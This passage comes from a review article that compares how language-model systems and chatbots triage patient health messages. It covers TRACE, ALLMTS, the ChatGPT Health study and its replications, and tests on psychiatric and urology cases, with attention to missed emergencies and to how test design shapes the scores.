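| Model with a list of danger signs | 0.565 (0.483–0.646) | 0.654 (0.586–0.724) | 64 | 44 |
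| Model with the written rules | 0.837 (0.776–0.891) | 0.586 (0.541–0.633) | 24 | 87 |
| TRACE without inferred context | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.626 (0.577–0.679) | 28 | 71 |
| TRACE | 0.810 (0.741–0.871) | 0.620 (0.571–0.672) | 28 | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the written rules. Compared with using the list of danger signs, it missed 40 fewer emergencies and raised 43 more false alarms, so its accuracy barely changed, from 74.7% to 74.0%. That trade is worthwhile for anyone who considers a missed emergency even slightly worse than a false alarm. The rules did more than make the model flag more messages. With the list, it had left 300 messages unflagged, 64 of them emergencies. Flagging 83 of those at random would have caught about 18 emergencies, while the model with the rules flagged 83 more messages and caught 40 more emergencies.

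Moving the decision out of the model and into a program brought no clear gain in accuracy. TRACE missed four more emergencies than the model with the rules in its prompt and raised 14 fewer false alarms. By these counts, TRACE is better only if a missed emergency is less than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so at the 20 to 1 ratio used earlier, the model with the rules would be the better choice. But the intervals overlap widely, and Jagga and colleagues don't claim that either is more accurate. TRACE caught fewer emergencies than the model with the rules in routine pregnancy (41 against 46, out of 54) and more in high-risk pregnancy (29 against 26, out of 32), though differences this small could easily be chance.

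The labels limit how high any system could score, because the two clinicians who assigned them agreed only moderately (kappa 0.626). Where they disagreed, the senior clinician's label became the final one, so the other clinician matched the final labels 83% of the time. TRACE was not far behind, matching them on 76% of the test messages (kappa about 0.51).

Those clinicians work for Noora and follow its protocol, which is also the source of the rules. As with MATRI, the test therefore partly measures whether the system follows its own organization's policy. The messages have a clear advantage over MATRI's profiles because patients wrote them, with their own omissions and wording.

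### Why inferring context made no difference

TRACE caught 119 emergencies whether or not the model looked for context in the message. Even without that step, the rules could still use the trimester, due date or baby's age in the stored record, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stage of pregnancy matters for triage.

Suppose a woman in her third trimester writes "baby is not moving" without saying how far along she is. If her record lists the trimester, the rule for reduced movement applies whether or not her message mentions it. The result shows that what patients wrote about timing rarely changed the decision once the service had a record. To measure how much timing matters, researchers would have to hide the record too, or swap in the wrong trimester, and count how many decisions changed.

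A chatbot that anyone can message without registering has no such record, so inferring context could matter much more there. Records also go out of date. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE will assign the wrong tier if a rule depends on context that is missing from the message and missing or wrong in the record. Knowing only that a patient is in the third trimester is also not enough to apply the limits at 34 and 37 weeks for contractions and leaking fluid, although a program could calculate the week from a stored due date.

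### Two missed emergencies

While refining TRACE on a separate set of labelled messages, the team identified which step had caused each mistake. One message reported that a pregnant woman's blood pressure had risen to 167. If that was the upper reading, it is priority 1 on AWHONN's index even without symptoms. The model correctly identified both the severe hypertension and the pregnancy, but the rule covered only women in the high-risk pregnancy category, and this patient's record listed her under general health. The team fixed this by extending the rule to all pregnancies.

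In the other message, a woman in her third trimester wrote that the date of her operation had passed and that she had completed nine months. The model extracted no symptoms, because none of the 184 on its list meant "overdue", so no rule applied. The risk of stillbirth rises as a pregnancy continues past its due date. The American telephone guideline on fetal movement, TriageLogic's *Pregnancy* (2026), lists 41 weeks or more as an example of a high-risk condition.

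Widening the blood pressure rule doesn't affect what the model does. Fixing the overdue pregnancy case would take more testing because it needs a new symptom as well as a new rule. The symptom list is part of the model's instructions, so a new entry could change how it handles other messages, and the team would have to run the model again to check.

### How ALLMTS carries out a nurse's guideline

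ALLMTS applies the Schmitt-Thompson after-hours guidelines for adults, which nurses already follow. Its input is the note a nurse writes during a call, not a message from the patient. The notes in its test set have a median length of 81 words and describe the complaint, its history, other symptoms and past illnesses.

Janiszewski and colleagues describe three main stages, the first of which is choosing a guideline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling. A semantic search narrows 314 guidelines to the 50 whose titles best match the note, and the model picks one. It chooses the more specific guideline when two apply, and a life-threatening condition takes precedence.

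Next, the model answers every question in that guideline with true or false. Some questions have several parts, which the program combines by ordinary logic. For example, the answer to a question about vomiting blood is true only if the patient vomited and there was blood in it, unless the blood was just a few red streaks that appeared only once.

Finally, the program applies the first-positive rule: it gives the advice for the most urgent question answered "true", as a nurse does at the first "yes". If that question points to another guideline, the program switches to it and starts again. If every answer is false, it makes no recommendation, which happened in 9 of 566 test cases.

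One published case involves a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago and recovered within five minutes. The correct advice is to go to the emergency department now, because a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain can precede a stroke. A nurse has already asked her about headache, speech problems and changes in vision, and the note records that she reported none.

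The 566 cases cover 14 levels of advice. In the table, under-triage includes cases with no recommendation. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Method | Correct level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| Model given the chosen guideline to read | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |

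As with TRACE, most of the improvement comes from access to the written rules. Letting the model read the chosen guideline and pick a level closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the model alone and ALLMTS. Answering each question separately and applying the first-positive rule added the remaining five points.

The 14-level comparison tests the bare model on finer distinctions than a three-tier router needs. A model can be wrong merely because it doesn't know the publisher's distinction between calling a doctor now and seeing one within four hours. When the bare model chose among five broader bands, it was right 67% of the time and over-triaged 25% of the time. ALLMTS's answers, converted to the same bands, were right 96% of the time. The bare model's remaining errors were mostly consistent. In ten runs on 50 cases, it got 12 cases wrong every time, so asking it repeatedly and taking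 the most common answer wouldn't help much.

### How much the 95% proves

The guidelines' publisher produced the test cases. A language model drafted each one to test one question in one guideline, and nurse editors revised the drafts until they contained enough detail to answer the question. If two editors disagreed about a case, they revised or discarded it, so the test contains few of the borderline cases over which nurses disagree. The test therefore shows that ALLMTS can find the intended question in a note designed to contain its answer. Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge that testing a system on cases built from its own guidelines is circular.

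ALLMTS also did slightly better than nurses on a subset of 50 cases, getting 49 right (98%) compared with 94.4% for the panel of five. The 95% confidence interval for 49 out of 50 runs from about 90% to nearly 100%, so the difference could be due to chance. In the full set, six of the 14 levels have at most seven cases each, and two of those have only one, so the overall score gives almost no information about how the system handles these six levels.

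ALLMTS did much worse on cases from earlier studies. On 43 short written cases from one study, it was right 41% of the time and under-triaged 34%. On 37 cases from another, it was right 58% of the time and under-triaged 29%. Part of the drop may come from converting its levels to each study's own scale. But clinical experts who reviewed the cases concluded that they lacked the detail the guidelines require, and that a nurse would have had to ask questions first. In the first set, over half of the errors were cases where ALLMTS found no "true" answer. In the second, most were definite recommendations at the wrong level.

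### When silence counts as "no"

ALLMTS treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, which computer scientists call a closed-world assumption. This is reasonable for a nurse's note, because a nurse who asks about chest pain and hears "yes" will write it down. It is less safe for a patient's own message, because patients may leave out chest pain if they don't realise it matters. Language models can have the same problem. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who reports a headache but doesn't volunteer that it reached its worst within seconds, a sign of bleeding around the brain. A language model that doesn't ask about this sends her for routine follow-up.

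The fetal movement guideline shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant writes, "Baby is moving less today, only hiccups. Is this normal?" without saying how far along she is. Almost every question about movement in this guideline begins with a condition on the week of pregnancy. The table shows the result of applying ALLMTS's rule by hand to the questions relevant to her message.

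| Level of advice | Question | Week not given | 30 weeks given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and delivery, within the hour | At least 23 weeks, and she thinks the baby is moving less? | No | Yes |
| Call a doctor now | 20 to 22 weeks, and no movement for over 8 hours? | No | Not needed |
| See a doctor within 3 days | 20 to 22 weeks, and no movement felt so far? | No | Not needed |
| Home care | A question about the baby's hiccups? | Yes | Not needed |

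If she mentions the week, the advice is to be at a hospital within the hour, unless her own doctor decides otherwise. If she leaves it out, the first question with a "yes" is about hiccups, and the advice is to stay at home. If she leaves out the hiccups too, no question has a "yes" and the system makes no recommendation. That failure is safer, provided the chatbot doesn't treat a missing recommendation as pass-through.

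The week of pregnancy can also determine which guideline applies. ClearTriage's *Adult AH Womens Health Protocol Index* (2025) lists separate guidelines for vaginal bleeding before and after 20 weeks, and for labour and preterm labour. A system that guesses the wrong guideline will answer the wrong questions, even if it reads the message accurately.

The ALLMTS paper presents the first-positive rule as the one nurses follow, but the software omits a condition that nurses have to meet. The guide from Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content instructs nurses to ask whenever an answer is unknown or unclear, and to know the answers to all the questions at one level before moving down to the next. It also advises them to arrange for the patient to be seen when in doubt. When using the fetal movement guideline, a nurse asks about the week of pregnancy among the first questions.

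TRACE has a milder form of the same problem. Its published rule for reduced fetal movement requires the second or third trimester, so the rule doesn't apply if neither the message nor the record gives the trimester. Noora's nurses are trained to ask for missing context, but TRACE doesn't ask for it.

### Keeping "unknown" as an answer

Janiszewski and colleagues are developing a version of ALLMTS with a third answer, "unknown", that prompts a question or a handover to a nurse. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this idea on clinical risk scores, which add up points for findings such as age and test results. A language model marked each finding as present, absent or unknown, and a program then calculated every total still possible.

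On the HEART score for chest pain, for example, 0 to 3 points mean low risk and 4 to 6 mean moderate risk. If the note supports 2 points but omits a blood test worth up to 2 more, the total could be anything from 2 to 4. The missing test could move the patient from low to moderate risk, so the program requests it. If the note supported 0 points, the total could reach only 2, and there would be no reason to request the test because the patient would be at low risk whatever it showed.

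Across 1,200 invented emergency cases and six scores, treating missing findings as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Treating them as unknown and asking about some of them reduced this to 0.1%, with an average of 0.92 questions per case. Asking about every missing finding took 1.78 questions and was no more accurate. The 8.5% depends on the mix of cases, which Vera Zúñiga chose so that half the notes left the category open. That share may be close to reality, since only 52% of 584 real case reports contained enough information to settle the category. For the HEART score, only 13% did.

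Patients would answer less reliably than the simulated clinician in the main test. When Vera Zúñiga made that clinician leave 10% of questions unanswered and answer another 5% wrongly, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 87.0%, mostly because some cases stayed undecided. Assigning the undecided cases to the most serious category still possible kept under-triage at 0.3% but led to over-triage in roughly one case in ten.

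That fallback would cause much bigger problems in a safety router. A risk score has a handful of inputs, but the fetal movement guideline has 12 questions at its three most urgent levels, plus five that redirect the nurse elsewhere. A one-line message leaves nearly all of them unanswered. The router would send almost every user to hospital if it assumed the worst about each one, and many users would quit before the end if it asked them all.

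The cost rule can help the router choose which question to ask first. If a woman writes only that her baby is moving less, the chance that she also has an unmentioned severe headache is probably small, so the router can ask about that later or cover it with a line of conditional advice. It should first ask for her week of pregnancy, because that is uncertain and the advice depends on it. Making this choice systematically requires estimates of how often patients leave out each danger sign, which a list of rules doesn't contain.

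### What auditability buys

The main advantage of fixed rules is that staff can find and fix mistakes. One of TRACE's false alarms came from a woman in her fifth month of pregnancy who asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs. The model recorded "breathing difficulty" as if it were the mother's symptom, which triggered the rule for breathlessness. The vocabulary and rules were correct, so engineers had to fix the error. When a rule is wrong or missing, clinicians can correct or add it themselves, and they have added 48 rules since TRACE went into service in June 2026.

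Jagga and colleagues add that clinicians can do this without an expensive evaluation. Skipping the evaluation is safest when clinicians add an emergency rule, because the new rule can only add alarms. Narrowing a rule, as the team proposed for bleeding after a caesarean, can create missed emergencies. The rules run without the model, so the team could guard against this with little effort by saving the symptoms that the model extracted from its 769 labelled messages and rerunning the rules on them after every change.

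An audit also depends on somebody knowing that a mistake occurred. A nurse can object to a false alarm after seeing the rule that triggered it. A missed emergency is harder to notice because it usually triggers no rule and looks like a harmless message. The overdue pregnancy was discovered because clinicians had labelled every message in that set. In live use, such a case could go unnoticed unless a nurse happened to recognise it.

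Correct rules also cannot make up for an incorrect form. An analysis of *NSIDDx* (2026), a system that combines a language model with medical knowledge in a fixed format, found 26 cases in which symptoms the patient had denied were scored as present. For example, one patient who denied coughing up blood was scored as having done so. The later steps could not detect the error because the form recorded the symptom but not whether the patient had it. Storing the exact words behind each entry, as Vera Zúñiga's system does, at least lets a reviewer check the entry against them.

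*An overview of clinical decision support systems* reports that even the most advanced institutions struggle to keep their written rules up to date as medical knowledge changes. Rules can also fail because of errors in the lists they depend on. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe nine malfunctions in hospital software, some of which raised false alerts while others suppressed real ones. A common cause was a list of ways to give a drug that included some that don't carry it to the whole body. TRACE's rules depend on a similar list of 745 phrasings, and a phrase mapped to the wrong symptom would affect every rule that uses that symptom.

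Making TRACE auditable adds little to its computing cost. It costs 0.093 US cents per message, excluding translation, compared with 0.060 cents for the model with the rules in its prompt. At 50,000 messages a month, that is about $47 instead of $30, though Jagga and colleagues regard the difference as an obstacle to growth.

It is harder to estimate how many extra emergencies a service would miss by using a fixed program. Such a program can't act on a danger that nobody listed, while a model with the same rules in its prompt might recognise one from its general knowledge. A service could run both and flag a message if either classifies it as an emergency. On the 427 test messages, this would have missed at most 24 emergencies instead of TRACE's 28, and raised between 87 and 160 false alarms instead of 73. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many emergencies both systems missed, and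 on how many extra flags the nurses have time to read.

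## Tests with complete written cases: ChatGPT Health and its replications

MATRI, TRACE and ALLMTS choose a tier by published steps. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT advise far more people, but outsiders can't inspect how they choose between same-day and emergency care. Outsiders can only submit a case and compare the reply with a clinician's label.

Most such tests use vignettes, so every system receives the same complete case. But the writer of the case has already decided which facts matter, and that decision is a large part of triage.

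In 2015, Semigran and colleagues tested 23 symptom-checker apps on 45 vignettes drawn from textbooks and similar sources. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, ten of which used Semigran's cases or adaptations of them. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the same few dozen cases, which have been public long enough that they may be in language models' training data. Accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual apps, from 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Average accuracy also varied with the urgency of the case.

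| Correct advice | Apps | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Urgent care | 53.3% | 16.7% (one study) | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

These language models, mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, recognised emergencies about as often as laypeople did. Their 16.7% figure for urgent care, the level nearest the same-day tier, comes from a single study. Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because the vignettes were more clear-cut than the problems people enter. One of the exceptions, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023), used 37 real emergency department patients. Physicians rated ChatGPT 3.5's advice unsafe for 41% of these patients, ChatGPT 4.0's for 22% and that of the symptom checker Ada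 for 14%.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. By 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 of its replies for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood pressure and laboratory results. They submitted each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether an obstacle such as transport or insurance made care hard to reach.

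The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message, explain its view in up to 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. Three physicians set the reference labels and agreed closely (kappa 0.90). For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and the table gives the results for those.

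| Level | Advice | Nearest router tier | Replies | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | Pass-through | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | See a doctor in the next few weeks | Pass-through | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | See a doctor within 24–48 hours | None | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Emergency | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

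This scale has no separate level for same-day care, so a chatbot that would advise someone to see a doctor this afternoon must either send them to an emergency department or choose a level that lets them wait until the day after tomorrow.

The other 30 vignettes had two acceptable levels, and for 24 of them those levels were C and D. These 24 include suspected appendicitis and a possible blood clot in the leg, for which "today" might be the most natural advice. The chatbot chose C in 72.7% of these cases, but either letter counted as correct. As a result, 384 of the 960 replies could hardly show whether the chatbot distinguished correctly between urgent and emergency care.

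When the chatbot over-triaged mild cases, it mostly did so by one level, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department. It over-triaged in 61 of 64 replies when the message gave only symptoms, compared with 22 of 64 when the message also included findings such as test results. For example, a patient with a sore throat could stay at home if a test for bacterial infection was negative, but the chatbot usually advised seeing a doctor if the message didn't mention a test.

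Other people's opinions changed the advice only in the borderline cases, where the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 replies (13.3%) when the patient reported an opinion and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes this to friends and relatives who minimised the symptoms, but its methods section describes some of the comments as false alarms, and 19 of the 40 shifts were towards more urgent care. Of the 32 shifts with a comment, 30 stayed within the levels the physicians had accepted. This shows that irrelevant remarks can change the chatbot's advice in borderline cases, but it is weaker evidence that reassurance makes the chatbot miss emergencies. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the data are compatible with an under-triage rate for Black patients between 8 percentage points lower and 14 points higher than for white patients.

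ChatGPT Health also shows a banner with a suicide crisis line, which works much like a template reply. It appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had a method in mind, it appeared in all 16 replies when the vignette gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 when it included normal laboratory results. It never appeared in 32 replies about another patient in the paper's supplement, a sleep-deprived new parent who also had a method in mind. MATRI's fixed patterns for suicidal thoughts can miss unusual wording, but a normal blood test elsewhere in the message wouldn't stop them from matching.

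### Four vignettes behind the headline

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from 33 of 64 replies to four vignettes. The vignettes cover only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Vignette | Under-triaged replies |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with findings | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
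| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma alone would have given a rate of 88%, and ketoacidosis alone 16%. The 16 variants add little independent information because the changes in race, sex and circumstances rarely altered the advice. One of the journal's reviewers made the same objection in the published peer review file, arguing that the 960 replies are not 960 separate stress tests.

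After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 replies. Pooling all six conditions would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%, but this rate depends just as much on which emergencies the testers chose, so it isn't the true rate either. The team ran the added cases on 27 January, by which time OpenAI may have changed the model.

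None of the scenarios involves a physical symptom of pregnancy, so designers can't apply any of these rates directly to a maternity router. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the chatbot recognises emergencies with classic signs but performs worse when the danger lies in how the illness may progress. This contrast is more relevant to maternity care than the rates are, because pre-eclampsia and a slowly separating placenta can also look mild at first.

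OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower objected to the design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reports a statement to CNBC that OpenAI intends the product for ongoing conversations, in which users can ask follow-up questions and add context. According to Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, the company also welcomed independent research and said it continuously updates the model. Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, announced plans to test later versions in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

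Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that the chatbot is unlikely to do better in practice because real users would give less complete information. This assumes that requiring it to answer with a letter did little to worsen its performance. A reviewer had suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and converting its replies into levels afterwards, but the team kept the letter format and listed it as a limitation.

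### What happens when the answer format changes

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. They ran one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, with no added opinion or obstacle to care, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three alternatives with the same clinical facts. For two of the alternatives, a language model rewrote the vignette in a patient's voice. A physician checked all 60 rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content.

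Two language models then converted each free-text reply into a letter, following instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
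| Patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's voice | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points across the four formats, but the under-triage rate for emergencies tripled from the best format to the worst. The emergency figures again come from only two conditions, with at most 12 replies per vignette in each format. The results partly support OpenAI's objection, since the format clearly affects the score, but the original exam-style prompt produced the fewest missed emergencies.

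Every free-text miss on the emergency vignettes was scored C. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues read the replies, the advice was usually to be seen the same day, and the scale has no category for that. Much of the advice was also conditional. A keyword search classed 60% of all patient-voice free-text replies, and 34 of the 48 replies to the emergency vignettes, as conditional.

For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the typical advice was to check his blood sugar and ketones (acids the body makes when it lacks insulin) immediately, go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't check them, and otherwise be seen that day. The two judging models scored this kind of reply as C in 15 of 24 judgements, even though a patient who followed it would wait a few hours only if his readings were reassuring. When the models that gave the advice had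 to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D all 12 times.

An earlier version of the paper claimed that format, not capability, causes triage failure. On 17 scenarios that the team had produced with language models, accuracy was 6.4 points higher when models answered patient-style messages freely than in the exam format. In a separate test on that set's asthma case, three models chose the emergency level in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 runs when they had to give a letter, but each recommended emergency care in all 25 when answering freely. The replication with the original vignettes found a difference in the opposite direction. The current version withdraws the general claim that natural interaction corrects triage failures, and its title now includes "not only model capability".

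The two results are compatible because forcing a choice between C and D can push a model either way. A model that leans towards emergency care may choose C if the case includes some reassuring signs, while one that would have given a conditional plan may choose D. The paper also summarises related work on smaller models by some of the same researchers, which found that internal features for medical concepts were active while the model read the case but inactive when it picked a letter. The format therefore seems to affect how the model chooses an answer more than how it reads the symptoms.

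The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added several paragraphs of instructions asking the model to act as an experienced frontline clinician, to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient, and to choose one of four levels of care. Accuracy on the patient-voice vignettes rose from 74.2% to 90.0% for GPT-5.3 Instant but fell from 80.8% to 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A router's designers therefore can't assume that instructions that help one model will help its replacement.

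Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region. They used the underlying models directly, without the instructions and safeguards that a company adds to a product. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so the design can't fully separate changes in what the models recommended from changes in how the judges scored it. A stricter test would score one set of replies in several ways.

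The 17% is also not directly comparable with the original 52%, which pools 16 variants of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four variants that the replication used, or 25%. With so few cases, neither figure shows that the other models are safer.

### The asthma case

The patient is a 36-year-old man who has been wheezing for 12 hours. He has used his rescue inhaler four times, with only partial relief. In the version with findings, his blood oxygen is 93–94% and his peak flow, which measures how fast he can breathe out, is 62% of his personal best. The carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised, at 46 mmHg. Fast breathing normally lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that he is tiring and could soon stop breathing adequately. But he can still speak in full sentences and isn't using his neck muscles to breathe.

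ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but gave more weight to his ability to speak in full sentences and usually told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. The table shows how often each system sent him to the emergency department, with both counts where the two judging models disagreed.

| System and format | With findings | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
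| ChatGPT Health, original prompt | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Six other models, original prompt | 12 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Six other models, original wording, free text | 5 or 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Six other models, patient's voice, free text | 7 or 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Six other models, patient's voice, letter only | 12 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

When the case included findings, ChatGPT Health's advice looks like a real failure, because six other models given the same facts and the same four lettered options chose the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and it may have done worse partly because that model is smaller than most of those in the replication.

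The symptoms-only version is harder to judge. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the oxygen, airflow and carbon dioxide readings but kept the emergency label, even though those readings were much of the reason for the label. MATRI's benchmark has a similar weakness, because clinicians assigned the tier before anyone wrote the question. In free-text replies to the symptoms-only case, the six models recommended that the patient be seen the same day, within hours, at an urgent care centre or emergency department. A physician on Fraile Navarro's team reviewed one of these replies and considered level C both an accurate reading of the advice and appropriate for the patient.

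Part of this dispute arises because the scale has no same-day tier. "Within hours" and "within 24–48 hours" are very different instructions for a man whose inhaler has stopped working, but both are scored as C. On a three-tier router's scale, the models' advice would count as same-day care, which would still be under-triage if he needs an emergency department now. At the 20 to 1 ratio used earlier, he needs one if the delay would harm more than about one in 21 patients like him. Neither study estimated that probability, and three physicians agreeing on a label is not a substitute for an estimate.

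Newer models still sometimes give advice that is not urgent enough for serious breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) assessed 50 replies about high-risk respiratory problems from each model. The advice was not urgent enough in 8% of replies from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

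### Psychiatric emergencies: few misses and many false alarms

A much larger set of cases gave a lower under-triage rate. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four levels. The scale was nearly the same as Ramaswamy's, but its second level meant assessment within a week. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 replies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). All 23 replies placed the emergency at the 24–48 hour level.

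The reasoning in these misses resembles that in the asthma case, because in both tests the chatbots gave more weight to the absence of one well-known sign than to the signs that were present. Here, they often recognised that someone was deteriorating severely or could no longer stay safe, but recommended less urgent care because the person wasn't actively suicidal or violent.

The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, but also in 95.6% of all their rated answers, so high confidence didn't distinguish errors from correct advice. ChatGPT Health, which gave its confidence as a percentage, averaged 79.3% when correct and 76.1% when wrong, and the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for vignette difficulty. A router that abstains only when the model reports low confidence would rarely abstain on the cases the model gets wrong.

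Of the 786 errors in the psychiatric test, 763 were over-triage. Accuracy was lowest, at 19.6%, for people who needed assessment within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health did best on its middle levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency but set different boundaries between levels, so the weakness was mainly calibration. When the team adjusted those boundaries separately for each chatbot, accuracy rose without reducing emergency detection, even on newly worded messages. Those messages described the same patients, though, so the adjustment might not work for new patients.

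Allowing free-text answers did not increase under-triage in this test. When the researchers removed the four levels from the instructions and asked for one sentence of advice, the chatbots still recommended immediate assessment for 96.2% of emergencies. One possible reason is that the messages were far more detailed than most real ones. A language model wrote them from the vignettes. Their median length was 564 words, and they included every fact needed for triage. Even so, 50 clinicians who read summaries of the cases often disagreed. On average, any two chose the same level 63.1% of the time. Microsoft, which makes its own health chatbot, paid for those ratings and employs some of the researchers.

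### How the instructions and the scoring rule affect the result

In a Japanese test, *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, six urgent scenarios with various patient backgrounds. Between 99.7% and 100% of the replies recommended less urgent care than the minimum Harada had set. The test's design partly explains this result. For a sudden severe headache that worsened with movement, the most common recommendation was self-care.

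The prompt, however, told the model to behave as a layperson, not a clinician. The replies may therefore show what the model expects an untrained person to do rather than what it would advise a patient to do. Harada also set the acceptable actions from published Japanese guidance without asking clinicians to rate the cases. These choices make the 100% a poor estimate of how a health chatbot would perform.

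The model often recommended acting immediately but gave self-care as the action, so a test that scored only the timing would have counted those replies as urgent. When Harada turned off most of the randomness in the model's output, agreement between repeated runs on urgent cases rose from 0.44 to 0.91 with one of the prompts, but the recommendations were no safer.

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of England's health service. All three were right on nine of ten vignettes. NHS 111's error was to offer a nurse's call to a patient with acute glaucoma who needed an emergency department. Both chatbots unnecessarily sent a patient with a kidney infection to an emergency department. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to nearly 100%.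 One physician wrote the cases, set the labels and scored the answers.

Brown used only two levels, emergency department or not, so a same-day appointment counted the same as staying at home. If a reply listed several options, Brown scored the most urgent one. One vignette described an ectopic pregnancy, with abdominal pain, bleeding and a missed period. Gemini recommended the emergency department but also suggested less urgent options, and Brown counted the reply as correct. Fraile Navarro's replication, which scores only the main recommendation, could have scored this reply differently. It counted advice to go to "urgent care or the emergency department" for asthma as a miss, while Brown's rule would have counted it as correct. Neither rule measures the risk Brown points out, that a patient may pick the least urgent option on the list.

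*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for six more recent models on 50 vignettes in Chinese. The models gave open-ended answers, which two urologists sorted into emergency care, a routine outpatient visit or observation at home. Half the vignettes were emergencies, and the models recognised between 93.3% and 100% of them. They did less well on the less urgent cases, correctly identifying 78.6% to 88.1% of those that needed an outpatient visit and 51.5% to 87.9% of those suitable for observation at home, depending on the model.

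The most serious error that Cai and colleagues describe involves the choice between same-day and emergency care. A 58-year-old man with diabetes had numbness and swelling between the legs and a slight fever, which suggested Fournier gangrene, a fast-spreading infection that needs surgery. Claude Opus 4.8 advised a clinic visit "today or tomorrow", and an emergency department visit only if his temperature passed 38.5 °C, the swelling spread or he developed substantial pain.

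That advice is conditional, like the advice for ketoacidosis. But the man with possible ketoacidosis can check his blood sugar at once, and goes to hospital if he can't, while the man with possible gangrene has to wait until the infection gets worse. A scoring rule that accepted all conditional advice would pass both replies, and one that ignored the conditions would fail both. A better rule would depend on whether a patient who has the dangerous condition would meet the trigger straight away.

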